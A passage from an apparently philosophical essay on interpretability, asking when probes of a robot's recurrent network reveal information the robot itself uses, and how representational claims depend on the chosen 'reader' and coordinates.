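But the robot depends on it, because reversing the activity of either neuron alone reverses the turn, while reversing both leaves it unchanged. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in trained networks, the smallest of which could recall sequences that linear probes could not decode. *Pareto Probing* reports a criticism by Saphra and Lopez that most of a network's representations are not trained explicitly to make information linearly separable, so we have little reason to expect them to do so.

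Harding's approach can handle this case if we choose the probes well. The part of the network downstream of x₁ and x₂ contains two nonlinear units, so a plausible probe should be allowed two as well. Similarly, a state early in the maze's corridor affects the turn through the recurrent connections, the robot's body and the walls, as well as through the linear readout.

More powerful probes alone can't solve the problem, because they would also detect the lamp and much else that the robot ignores. We can distinguish the agreement between x₁ and x₂ from the lamp by changing each, since only changing the agreement affects the turn.

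### Naming the reader

A claim also doesn't have to be invariant to be useful. Suppose an engineer wants a warning light that comes on before each left turn, and the only available circuit computes a weighted sum of the 1,400 activities. The circuit can do this only if a flat boundary separates the two groups of states. A curved relabelling could destroy that property, but the circuit always receives the original activities.

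Anyone can check the claim once it specifies how the activity is read: a weighted sum of these activities, measured in these units, predicts the next turn. A colleague who works in other coordinates can convert back and test it. Similarly, "water boils at 100" is false for someone who uses Fahrenheit, but "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at normal pressure" is true for everyone. Debs and Redhead (2007) argue in *Objectivity, Invariance, and Convention* that physics can likewise represent the world objectively while depending on conventions.

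This makes objectivity easy to obtain, perhaps too easy, because every result that depends on coordinates becomes a fact about a state and a reader together, including the discovery that a particular probe decodes the lamp. We therefore have to ask what the reader is and what depends on it. A researcher's probe is the right reader for the claim that people can predict the robot's next turn, whether or not the network uses the same information. But if the claim is that left and right make a difference to the robot, the reader has to be the robot's own readout, acting through its recurrent connections and its body.

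A robot can also begin to use a trace that previously only an outsider could read. If the engineer connects the lamp probe to the robot's brakes so that the robot stops whenever the lamp is on, the lamp's trace begins to control what the robot does, even though the engineer has not changed any connections in the reservoir.
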